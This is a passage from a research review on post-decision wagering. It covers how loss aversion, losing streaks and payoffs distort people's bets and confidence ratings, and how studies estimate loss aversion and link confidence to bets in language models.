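Fleming and Dolan suggest that the prospect of a large sum may make it harder for people to monitor difficult decisions, since large rewards can impair performance in other tasks. If so, people might also have judged the letters less well, but Fleming and Dolan did not find this. The cause remains uncertain, and a drop in 13 people at one of three display times needs replication. If the drop is real, correcting for the criterion does not remove all the influence of the stakes.

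An experiment by Dienes and Seth also suggests that loss aversion makes people bet low. Seventy students learned an artificial grammar and then judged new strings. Forty of them bet one or two sweets on each judgment, while the other thirty said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The groups were about equally accurate, at 65% and 67%, but the bettors bet only one sweet 63% of the time, while the other students said they were guessing 46% of the time.

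Dienes and Seth also asked the last 50 students how much they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and then with a £100 prize. They took lower offers as a sign of greater risk aversion. Among the 30 bettors in this group, the more risk-averse students placed bets that separated right from wrong answers less well, and the correlation between the lottery offers and this sensitivity was 0.52. Among the 20 who gave verbal reports, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant.

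A stricter criterion does not explain this result. People who save the high bet for their surest answers should be right more often when they bet high, but the more risk-averse students were right less often. Dienes and Seth suggest that such people may be most anxious when they bet high. The groups were small, and the result does not isolate loss aversion because the lottery question measures a general dislike of risk. But the result again links attitudes to money with sensitivity, the part of the measure that caution is not supposed to affect.

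### The Iowa gambling task

Loss aversion is harder to separate from ignorance in the Iowa gambling task, because a player can choose a good deck and still turn over a losing card. A player can also know that a deck makes money over time without knowing how much to bet on the next card. Konstantinidis and Shanks (2014), in *Don't bet on it!*, examined wagering as a measure of awareness in decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Researchers who cite their work name loss aversion and the difficulty of defining the best betting strategy as obstacles to the method.

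If players start betting high only some time after they start preferring the good decks, they may have learned which decks are good without knowing it, or they may know and still be cautious. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* (2012) describes an attempt to distinguish these explanations. The researchers measured each person's risk aversion separately and used it in a model to predict the bets. They found that risk aversion explained only part of the delay.

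They also found no correlation between the separate measure and the same people's risk aversion in the game. They suggest that the caution in the game may itself be unconscious. Attitudes to risk may also depend on the task, in which case a researcher cannot reliably measure someone's s with one set of gambles and use it to correct their bets in another.

### Betting more after losing

A player's recent results can distort bets too. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014) had students predict whether a computer roulette wheel would stop on red or black. The wheel had equal numbers of red and black segments, and the predictions were no better than chance. Each student played 90 rounds. One group of 40 rated their confidence on a nine-point scale and won 10p for each correct prediction. A second group of 39 started with £5 and bet between 10p and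 90p on each prediction.

The bettors staked more as a losing streak grew longer. Each extra loss in a row raised the odds of an above-average bet by about a third, and after four losses the odds were 2.8 times as high as after one. Longer winning streaks had no reliable effect. In the other group, confidence was higher after a win than after a loss but did not change with the length of either streak.

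The difference might have arisen because only the bettors could lose money. Studer and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, in which 40 students rated their confidence and lost 10p for each wrong prediction. Their ratings did not rise during losing streaks either. The analysis excluded between 22% and 30% of each group, mostly for always choosing the same colour or always giving the same rating or bet. Different people gave the ratings and the bets, so the study cannot show that one person's bets and ratings diverge. Even so, losing streaks had clearly different effects on bets and ratings.

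Studer and colleagues interpret the larger bets as an attempt to win back losses, which gamblers call chasing. The same utility curve can produce both loss aversion and chasing. At the start of the game, the bettor with s = 2.25 and a loss exponent of 0.9 would turn down a £1 bet on red or black at even odds. Now suppose this bettor is £1 down and still measures gains and losses from the starting balance. If they bet another £1, they will either break even or end up £2 down. Being £2 down feels only 1.87 times as bad as being £1 down, so an even chance of either outcome feels better than staying £1 down, and the bettor takes the bet with no change in confidence.

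This explanation holds only if players still count earlier losses when they place a new bet. Studer and colleagues cite work by Alex Imas in which the extra risk-taking disappeared once people had handed over the money they had lost. An experimenter can also keep streaks from influencing wagers by not telling players what they have won or lost until the end of the test, as Dienes and Seth did with the students.

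The roulette bets still partly reflected what students believed. After a run of one colour, students tended to predict the other, a mistake called the gambler's fallacy. They were most likely to bet high when they predicted the end of a long run, and ratings also rose with the length of a run. These predictions were no more likely to be right than any others, but the students seem to have believed in them.

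### Confidence ratings and unequal penalties

The losing streaks did not change confidence ratings, but payoffs can affect ratings in other ways. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025), Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues asked people whether a line was longer or shorter than a 400-pixel reference line, and whether their confidence was high or low. In one condition, participants lost 5 points for wrongly answering "long" and 1 point for wrongly answering "short". The experimenters later reversed the penalties. On some trials, participants instead reproduced the line's length with a mouse, and they did not know which task was coming while they looked at the line.

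Participants avoided the answer with the larger penalty. The line length at which they switched from "short" to "long" shifted by roughly 16 to 25 pixels between the two penalty schemes. The length at which they were least confident shifted in the same direction, by about 4 to 16 pixels in the first experiment. This shift remained when they gave their rating after the answer instead of at the same time, but it was smaller and the evidence for it was weaker. The lines they reproduced did not change in length. A visual illusion, by contrast, changed the answers, the ratings and the reproductions.

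Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues conclude that confidence ratings do not reflect perception alone, even when no money depends on the rating itself. This is a problem for researchers who use ratings to find out what a person saw. It is less of a problem for measuring p, because penalties that change which answer people give can also change how confident they should be in it. If a wrong "long" loses five times as many points as a wrong "short", a player who wants to lose as few points as possible should answer "long" only when at least 83% sure. Someone who is 70% sure that the line is long should therefore answer "short", and low confidence in that answer is accurate because it has only a 30% chance of being right.

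The shift also does not show loss aversion, because s cancels when both kinds of mistake lose points. But the study shows that experimenters cannot assume payoffs leave a rating unaffected just because they apply only to the first-order answer.

### What wagers can still measure

Given these results, the share of correct answers that receive a high bet is a poor measure of confidence or awareness on its own. Sensitivity, or how well the bets distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, is more useful. Rahnev (2025) assessed many measures of how well people evaluate their own decisions and found that the measures depended only weakly on a person's general tendency towards high or low confidence. Many depended strongly on how well the person did the task, though, so a fair comparison needs conditions with similar accuracy. Most also gave inconsistent results when the same person was tested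 again, which makes them less suitable for ranking individuals.

Sensitivity is also hard to estimate if people rarely bet high. *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence* (2015) describes one remedy. The experimenters told participants that they could bet high all the time but should avoid always betting low, and encouraged them to bet high on even a vague hunch. Such instructions may produce enough high bets to estimate sensitivity, but the overall rate of high bets then depends partly on the instructions.

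Even with these precautions, wagers seem to have little advantage over ratings for adults who can describe their confidence. In Dienes and Seth's experiment, accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher on high bets than on low ones, while the corresponding gap for verbal reports was 15.2 points. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data ruled out an advantage for wagering of more than about 2 points. Jimenez and colleagues describe a comparison by Kristian Sandberg and others in which people identified briefly shown images and then used one of three four-point scales. Reports of how clearly they had seen the image followed accuracy most closely, then confidence ratings, then wagers.

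Wagers remain useful for young children and animals. Fleming and Dolan accept this use if researchers check whether the payoffs could explain an apparent change in awareness. With a monkey that bets tokens, for example, an experimenter can hold the stakes constant and test whether it bets more on correct answers than on wrong ones.

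## Whether language models weigh losses more than gains

People may bet low on an answer because they doubt it or because they dislike losing. To test whether language models behave as if they disliked losing, researchers offer them gambles with stated odds, such as a fair coin toss. The chance of winning the toss is one half whatever the model knows, so a refusal cannot be a sign of doubt about an answer.

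### Estimating s from coin tosses

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offer a model a series of coin tosses, which it can accept or refuse. Each toss wins $6 on tails and loses some amount on heads, and the loss rises by a dollar from one toss to the next. If the model accepts a loss of $4 but refuses a loss of $5, its break-even point lies between the two, so s is between 6/5 = 1.2 and 6/4 = 1.5. The researchers take the midpoint, 1.35.

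The method is too coarse to detect small departures of s from 1. A model that maximizes its expected winnings accepts the toss when the possible loss is $5 and refuses it when the loss is $7. At $6 the toss is fair, so accepting and refusing have the same expected value. If the model refuses the fair toss, the method gives s = 1.10, and if it accepts, 0.93. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 1.09, which Yechiam and Tarabeih call a very minor loss-aversion bias. A model that weighs losses and gains equally would score almost the same if it refused fair bets.

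A chooser who dislikes spread in the possible results turns down a fair toss even without loss aversion (s = 1). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates that all six models it tested would give up some average return on a portfolio to reduce the spread of its possible results.

Other researchers vary both the gain G and the loss L and fit a curve to all the answers together. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used a curve of this form:

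P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + gG − hL))

Here g and h are the weights on gains and losses, and s = h/g. If g is 0.3 and h is 0.6, then s = 2, and it takes two extra dollars of gain to offset one extra dollar of loss. The constant c captures any willingness or reluctance to gamble that doesn't depend on the amounts.

These gambles have to include both a possible gain and a possible loss. If every outcome is a gain, s doesn't enter the calculation. If every outcome is a loss, s multiplies the value of both options, so a model with a high s looks the same as one that chooses more consistently.

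### Estimates close to 1

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated s for nine models. They ran each model 30 times, with a new selection of gambles each time. Each run had 90 choices between a 50/50 gamble and a sure amount, with sums from £0.20 to £12. In a third of the choices, the gamble could win one amount or lose another, and the sure amount was zero.

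The table gives their estimates from these mixed gambles. The last column converts each estimate, s, into s/(1 + s), the confidence needed to accept a £1 bet at even odds.

| Model | s | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 51% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 52% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 52% |
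| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 61% |
| People (Tversky and Kahneman) | 2.25 | 69% |

The highest and lowest estimates are the least trustworthy. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble on 32% of trials when it was worth more than the sure option and on 23% when it was worth less, so its choices depended little on the payoffs, and none of the utility models fitted them well. GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time even when the sure option was worth more. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano followed the payoffs much more closely. Each took at least 94% of the gambles worth more than the sure option and at most 10% of those worth less, and their estimates all lie between 1.03 and 1.08.

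When the gamble and the sure amount were worth the same, most models usually took the sure amount. In a second experiment, framed as stock trading, some models followed expected value almost perfectly and never bought a stock whose possible gain equalled its possible loss. Fitting these models' choices gave s = 1.11, but any value slightly above 1 would have produced the same choices, so Marks and Vollberg do not interpret the figure.

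Tak and colleagues also found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, when it reasoned before answering. They did not estimate s for models that answered without reasoning, because those models' choices often broke basic rules of consistency, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A value of s fitted to such choices would not describe a stable attitude.

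How much the models differ from people depends on which estimate of human loss aversion is right. A meta-analysis of 150 studies found an average of 1.96, close to the classic figure. Yechiam and Tarabeih also cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies that found 1.31, and a reanalysis of those 150 studies, which Yechiam co-wrote, that found only 1.07 for gambles with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order. If 1.07 is correct, people and models hardly differ on such gambles.

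Models' ratings of how they would feel about losing are a poor guide to how they will bet, because the ratings and the gambles give different answers about loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg had the same nine models rate wins and losses one at a time, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale but losses of that size only about halfway down. When two of the models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses equally intensely, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more intensely.

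### Reasoning and conversational models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, follow expected value much more closely than conversational models, which answer directly. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices. One was between 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of 5,000, which is worth 4,000 on average, and another version turned the same amounts into losses. A risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble in the first version and the sure loss in the second, while people often do the opposite. None of the choices mixed gains with losses, so they cannot measure s, but they show how well a model's choices track expected value.

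The researchers correlated each model's choices with those of a risk-neutral calculator. Among the leading models, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was only 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked choices on which people tend to depart from expected value.

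The reasoning models gave nearly the same answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options or turned gains into losses. Conversational models often changed theirs, more than people did. Even so, their choices did not closely resemble people's, since no leading model's choices correlated with the human ones above 0.42.

Order effects can also bias estimates of s. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first and the experimenter always lists the sure amount first, the model will look loss-averse. Marks and Vollberg guarded against this by listing the gamble first in half of the choices.

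Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference between the two groups. When Ge and colleagues compared open models of the same family and size, the versions trained for mathematics or extended reasoning behaved like the leading reasoning models, while the ordinary chat versions did not. They also tested copies of models in the Olmo 3 family saved at successive stages of training. The reasoning version already followed the payoffs closely after the first stage, in which it learned from worked examples, and later stages changed little.

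### Gambles inside a story

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that prospect theory "emerges" in language models. He tested five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, on seven scenarios, such as a border dispute, a company merger and a championship game. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option with the same expected value. Each also had two versions, one stressing what the model could gain and the other what it could lose.

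In the border dispute, the models chose the moderately risky option 75% of the time in the loss version and 32% in the gain version. In the championship game, they chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% when the score was level. But in a career decision, they chose the safe option more often in the loss version, and in the merger, their choices differed little between versions. Reasoning models were no less affected than the others.

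These results are compatible with values of s near 1. Payne tested whether models take more risks when they are losing, which depends on the curvature of the utility function, not on s. His options also had equal expected values, so calculating them gave a model no reason to prefer one. In a response that Payne quotes, o3 calculates that the three options in a military scenario have the same expected value, then decides based on deterrence and the risk of escalation. By contrast, the reasoning models in the experiment by Ge and colleagues could usually choose by arithmetic.

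The versions of each story also differed in more than wording. In the loss version of the championship game, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. The safe option prevents the opponent from adding half a point to its lead, which is useless to a team that needs to win. GPT-4o gave this reason for choosing the riskiest option. A coach who weighed losses no differently from gains might make the same choice.

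When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 answered every time that they were indifferent between the options. But in the reasoning he quotes, o3 starts from a linear value function, which makes indifference the only correct answer. This is good evidence that o3 can do the arithmetic, but weaker evidence of how it weighs losses when no value function is specified.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found lasting differences between models in a setting closer to real betting. Six models played no-limit poker in sessions of 100 hands, first against copies of themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious, chose to put money into about 18% of hands, while GPT-5.4 did so in about 45%. When the six models played each other, the gap between these two widened and the other four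 changed little.

The researchers then raised the larger of poker's two compulsory bets from 10 chips to 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Most models played fewer hands, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cutting back the most, but Gemini's play hardly changed. These changes don't provide an estimate of s, because the odds in poker are uncertain and a player who enters few hands may think its hands are weak. The best number of hands to play also depends on the size of the compulsory bets, so a model that plays fewer could be playing better, playing worse or avoiding losses.

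### How prompts and fitting methods change the estimate

An estimate of s from one prompt may not hold for another. Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented experiment to GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 before offering them the coin tosses. Qwen's s was 1.74 when the people in the experiment had mostly avoided losses and 0.93 when they had mostly accepted the gambles. GPT-4o's s moved less, between about 1.2 and 1.07. The supposed number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

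In another test, GPT-4o first read the abstract of the meta-analysis that estimated human loss aversion at 1.96, and its s rose to 1.79. The prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the model may just have been following that instruction. The prompt with the invented experiment had no such instruction, so that result is better evidence that a description of human behaviour can change a model's choices.

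Tak and colleagues tried to induce fear in Qwen3-4B. When the prompt asked the model to simulate fear, it refused every mixed gamble, so they could not estimate s. When they instead shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with fear, it accepted some gambles but required an additional fixed gain before it would risk any loss, which is mainly a change in the formula's constant c.

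Estimates also differ because of how they are fitted. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports s = 1.54 for a Qwen model, noticeably above most of the estimates in the table. But it fits separate exponents for gains (1.06) and losses (0.93), so s gives the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain only when both are one unit. With these exponents, a loss weighs only 1.14 times as much as an equal gain at 10 units and 0.85 times as much at 100 units, leaving aside the study's separate adjustment for how the model treats probabilities. Llama 4 Maverick's 1.59 likewise falls to 1.16 for a £10 gamble.

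A fit can also fail altogether. When Ge and colleagues fitted the standard formula to the models' choices, several reasoning models came out with s = 1,000, the highest value allowed. Without mixed gambles, the data could not separate s from the consistency of the choices, so these values do not mean that the models were extremely loss-averse.

### What the estimates predict for wagers

If s is close to 1, a model offered even odds should bet high whenever it gives its answer more than about a 50% chance of being right. For the five models that followed the payoffs most closely in the experiment by Marks and Vollberg, loss aversion raises the cut-off from 50% to 51% or 52%. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, it raises the threshold for answering from 75% to about 76%, compared with 86% for someone with s = 2. If one of these models bets low on an answer it is 70% sure of, loss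 aversion is an unlikely explanation. The measure of its confidence may be wrong, or the model may not be working out which bet has the higher expected score.

Most of the models also turned down fair gambles, so they should bet low when they are only guessing, as post-decision wagering assumes.

Multiplying both sides of a bet by ten should barely change the cut-off, because the exponents for gains and losses differ by less than 0.03 in the fits for the same five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted values imply that it should bet slightly more readily as the stakes rise, with its cut-off falling from 54% for a £1 bet to 51% for a £10 bet. Fleming and Dolan's participants instead became more cautious as the stakes rose.

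These predictions assume that a model treats its own confidence like odds stated in a prompt. Tak and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They found that Qwen3-4B, which showed little loss aversion, strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one of equal expected value with unknown odds. Ge and colleagues also found that the conversational models they tested followed expected value less closely when they had to infer the odds from a list of past results. A model betting on its own answer isn't told the odds either, so it could bet cautiously even with s = 1. A researcher could test for this by offering the model two bets with the same payoffs, one on an answer it is 70% sure of and one on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

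## Whether a language model's bets follow its confidence

The simplest test would copy the human procedure. A model would answer a factual question, then choose how much to stake on that answer, at odds fixed by the experimenter. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead had models bet on other models' answers, future events or tasks they had not yet attempted, which makes it harder to tell what a small stake means.

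### Bets on other models' answers

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models bet fictional coins on six other models' answers to 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether 1,197 is divisible by both 13 and 3. For each answer, the betting model predicted whether the answer was right and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins at even odds. It made 150 predictions in a round, starting with a million coins, and could not stake more than its current balance. In a control condition, the same models made predictions without betting.

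Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max each went through all the questions three times in each condition, which gave 5,400 predictions with bets and 5,400 without. Predictions with larger stakes were more often correct:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

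Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .089). Todasco concludes that the bets are useful because they reveal a model's confidence, since a plain "yes" looks the same whether the model is 55% or 95% sure.

The table probably overstates how well the models could tell a safe prediction from a doubtful one. After each of the four rounds, the models learned which predictions had been right and what their new balance was. Accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, while the average balance at the start of a round grew from 1 million to 4.3 million coins. A model that spread its whole balance evenly in each round would have staked about 6,700 coins per prediction in the first and 28,700 in the last. Its predictions with larger stakes would have been more accurate even if it could not tell which predictions were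 safer. Because the table pools the rounds, this effect could account for much of the rise from 74% to 89%, but not for the 99%, which is well above the accuracy of any round.

The winnings also show little sign of skilful betting. The models finished with 6.7 million coins on average, whereas spreading the whole balance evenly would have produced about 7 million at each round's average accuracy.

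The models could also do well without judging the questions, because they had a short description of each answering model, including its approximate size. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two 22% and 38% of the time. Always predicting success for the strong four and failure for the weak two would have been correct 86% of the time. A large stake may therefore show that the bettor recognised a strong or weak model, which is a different skill from judging its own answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as a user's. It gives a further reason for caution, because good bets on others' answers may not carry over to a model's own.

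The prompt told the models to maximise their final balance, but they graded their stakes more finely than a bettor maximising expected coins would. Such a bettor would stake 100,000 coins on each of its surest predictions until the money ran out, and one coin on each of the rest. With the models' balances, it would have placed about 850 maximum bets over the nine runs. The models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more. Their stakes look more like those of a logarithmic bettor, who stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of its balance on a single bet at even odds, where p is its probability of winning. However, Todasco did not ask the models for probabilities, so their stakes can be compared only with their accuracy.

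Some of the smallest stakes had little to do with confidence in particular predictions. In one run, Qwen staked one coin on every prediction in the opening round, then bet much more once it had seen some results. Those 150 one-coin bets make up about a sixth of the lowest row in the table, and 70% of the predictions were right.

### Bets at market odds

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence and bets of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bets worked as in a prediction market, where 25 cents might buy a "yes" contract that pays $1 if the event happens. At that price, a bettor should buy "yes" if they think the event is more than 25% likely, and "no" if they think it is less likely than that. Each model had $100 and an instruction to maximise either a linear or a logarithmic utility function.

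The first test used a fair coin, which the market priced as if heads had a 25% or a 75% chance. In both cases, a bettor with linear utility should stake all $100 on the underpriced side, and one with logarithmic utility should stake a third of it. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models gave the exact amount every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small were exact with linear utility and fairly close with logarithmic utility. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right side but the wrong amounts, and Gemma 2 9B picked the wrong side in two of the four versions. Most of the models could therefore work out a good bet when the odds were known.

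Language models did much worse when they had to supply the probability themselves. Pal and colleagues took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence from token probabilities and by asking the model for a number. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's probability and asked for a bet.

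Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time. The GPT models did so less than half the time, while picking sides at random would match about half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a stake of zero would have been. Each model tended to choose the same side under both utility functions, so the bets were not random.

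### Whether the market price explains the mismatch

The models saw the market price only when they bet. A price based on the forecasts of at least 100 people is evidence about the event, so a sensible forecaster might revise its estimate after seeing the price. The bet could then be consistent with the new estimate but not with the old one.

This explanation accounts for the size of the bets better than their direction. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance, then learns that the market price implies 45%. If it lowers its estimate to 57.5%, halfway between the two, a logarithmic bettor's stake falls from about $45 to $23, but "yes" is still the better side. "No" would become the better side only if the model's estimate fell below 45%.

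If the model adopted the market price entirely, no bet would be worth making. But the prompt required a bet, so the model might pick a side almost arbitrarily and match its earlier confidence about half the time. Deference to the market could therefore explain many of the mismatches. It does not easily explain why most models' logarithmic bets did worse than not betting, because a model that agreed with the market should have staked very little.

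The models may also have formed a different estimate for reasons unrelated to the price. When their token probabilities were measured, they had to answer "T" or "F" at once, but when betting, they could reason and were instructed to estimate the probability first. Pal and colleagues' forecasting prompt also includes a worked example with an estimate ten points above the market price and a bet on "yes", which might have encouraged similar bets. To distinguish a changed estimate from a failure to act on confidence, researchers could show the models the price, ask for a probability, and compare it with the bet.

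Pal and colleagues think that faulty measures of confidence and unstable beliefs probably both contribute to the mismatch between models' confidence and their bets. In another experiment, they told models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers the models kept. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent of the seven models, keeping their answers more often when their confidence was higher. These two models' confidence was therefore related to some of their choices, even though it predicted their market bets poorly.

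### Bets with fixed payoffs

In a newer experiment, reported in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the odds contained no information about the event. Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

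For every case, the models answered 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, and four offered bets that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event was true and lost 1 point if it was false. A risk-neutral bettor should accept these bets when its confidence exceeds 33%, 20%, 10% and 5% respectively. Other prompts described the same choices as probability thresholds or as penalties for different mistakes.

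Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number for each case could predict the model's replies. They inferred this number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, from some replies and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, it usually ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other replies combined.

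These results suggest that the mismatch in the market experiment is not a general feature of language models. Smolin and Wilder tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and found that the relation between belief and choice was generally stronger in more capable models. Their study also used fixed payoffs, so either the models or the method could explain the better agreement.

Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice without one, though this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Loss aversion could cause it. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (s = 2), the cut-off for a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 rises from 33% to 50%, while s cancels when the prompt mentions only penalties for mistakes. A general reluctance to gamble would also raise the cut-off for bets, and Smolin and Wilder did not try to separate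 these explanations.

The choices were about patients, players and experiments, not answers the models had just given. The models could only accept or refuse each bet, so the experiment also does not show whether they would stake more when they were more confident.

### Accepting a task that might fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had Llama, GPT and Claude models bet on their own ability to write Python code. They offered the models a series of nine contracts, in which a correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Before attempting a task, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined the contract. Because the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

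All the models were overconfident. Even after seeing the results of earlier contracts, they predicted success more than half the time on average. Some still learned to make better decisions. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so an experimenter who saw only the decisions would have overestimated how much its confidence had changed.

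Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, and that poor decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high. Their best evidence is that a simple cut-off on stated confidence predicted nearly all the decisions. The cut-off could vary with the money earned so far.

They also report that every model's choices fitted a utility function that increases with money. That result adds little, because their method produces an increasing function from any set of cut-offs between 0 and 100%. If p is the cut-off at a given balance, the method sets

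value of the next dollar gained = (1 − p)/p × value of the last dollar gained

Both values are positive whatever p is, so this part of the test could not have failed.

The design also made it easier for decisions to agree with stated confidence than in the market experiment. The model had to write its chance of success and then its decision in the same reply, so it could make the decision fit the number even if that number would not otherwise have guided it. Pal and colleagues used a harder test by asking for confidence and bets separately.

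The estimated utility functions showed risk aversion in every model, meaning that the models required more than 50% confidence to accept a contract. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told them to decline any contract "on which you're not confident you can succeed" and warned them about earlier failures. Loss aversion could also explain it. A loss-averse bettor who counts each contract as a separate gain or loss requires the same confidence, above 50%, at every balance. This is hard to distinguish from the roughly constant risk aversion that most models showed over much of the range of balances.

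### A choice without a stake

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) develops the Delegate Game, in which a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The model's aim is to get as many team answers right as possible, so if the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when it is more than 60% sure. Loss aversion has no obvious role, since a wrong answer earns no points but doesn't lose any.

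Ackerman tested 17 models and controlled for obvious signs of difficulty, such as the topic and length of a question. The correlation between answering a question in the game and having answered it correctly before was at most 0.3. Decisions correlated more strongly with the spread of the models' earlier token probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. These choices contain a limited amount of information about confidence.

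Even without a stake, some models, especially OpenAI's, were biased against delegating, including when the teammate had been right every time. This bias resembles a lenient wagering criterion. Ackerman suggests that training may have taught some models to prefer answering.

### Varying stakes on a model's own forecasts

A few experiments let models choose how much to stake on their own predictions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models forecast 104 football matches and bet against a bookmaker. The correlation between confidence and stake was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude.

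Claude's bets could be consistent with its beliefs despite the negative correlation, because at market odds a good stake depends on how far the bettor's probability exceeds the market's. A bettor with logarithmic utility would stake 12.5% of its money on a team that it gives a 30% chance and the market gives 20%, but only about 6% on a favourite that it gives 70% and the market gives 68%. Claude staked more on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced, though these bets tended to lose. Grok's stakes followed its confidence closely, but their correlation with its supposed advantage over the market was only 0.13.

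A model that can calculate the right stake may still not bet that amount. In *KellyBench* (2026), a long test of sports betting, nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion in its reasoning, but many then used flat stakes or round numbers. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a version of the criterion but never used it to place bets, because of repeated formatting errors. It finished by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on one football match, so the size of that stake is not evidence of its confidence.

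*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) uses a task closer to the human version. A model sees ten treasure chests of two types, guesses which type hides a coin, and stakes between 5% and 95% of its points at even odds. The model can work out its chance of winning from the number of chests of each type, so it does not have to judge its own knowledge. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) has models bet on their own answers to questions, but the models learn how much to wager from earlier payouts. Their stakes could become useful signals of accuracy, but would not show how a model bets when an experimenter simply asks it to.

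The main designs differ from the human one as follows:

| Object of the bet | Stake | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, already given (human experiments) | Low or high | Even odds |
| Another model's answer | 1 to 100,000 coins | Even odds |
| Future event | Up to $100 | Market odds |
| Fact about a patient, player or experiment | 1 point | Win 2 to 19, lose 1 |
| Own success at a task not yet attempted | $1 | Even odds |
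| Own guess with visible chances | 5% to 95% of points | Even odds |

Todasco's experiment has the stakes most similar to those in post-decision wagering, while the coding contracts come closest to it in testing how well a model can predict its own success. A direct test could combine the two by letting a model choose how much to bet, at even odds, on an answer it has just given, and withholding the results until the end.

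### Confidence and commitment

A bet placed after an answer may also measure how committed a model is to that answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. It later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know".

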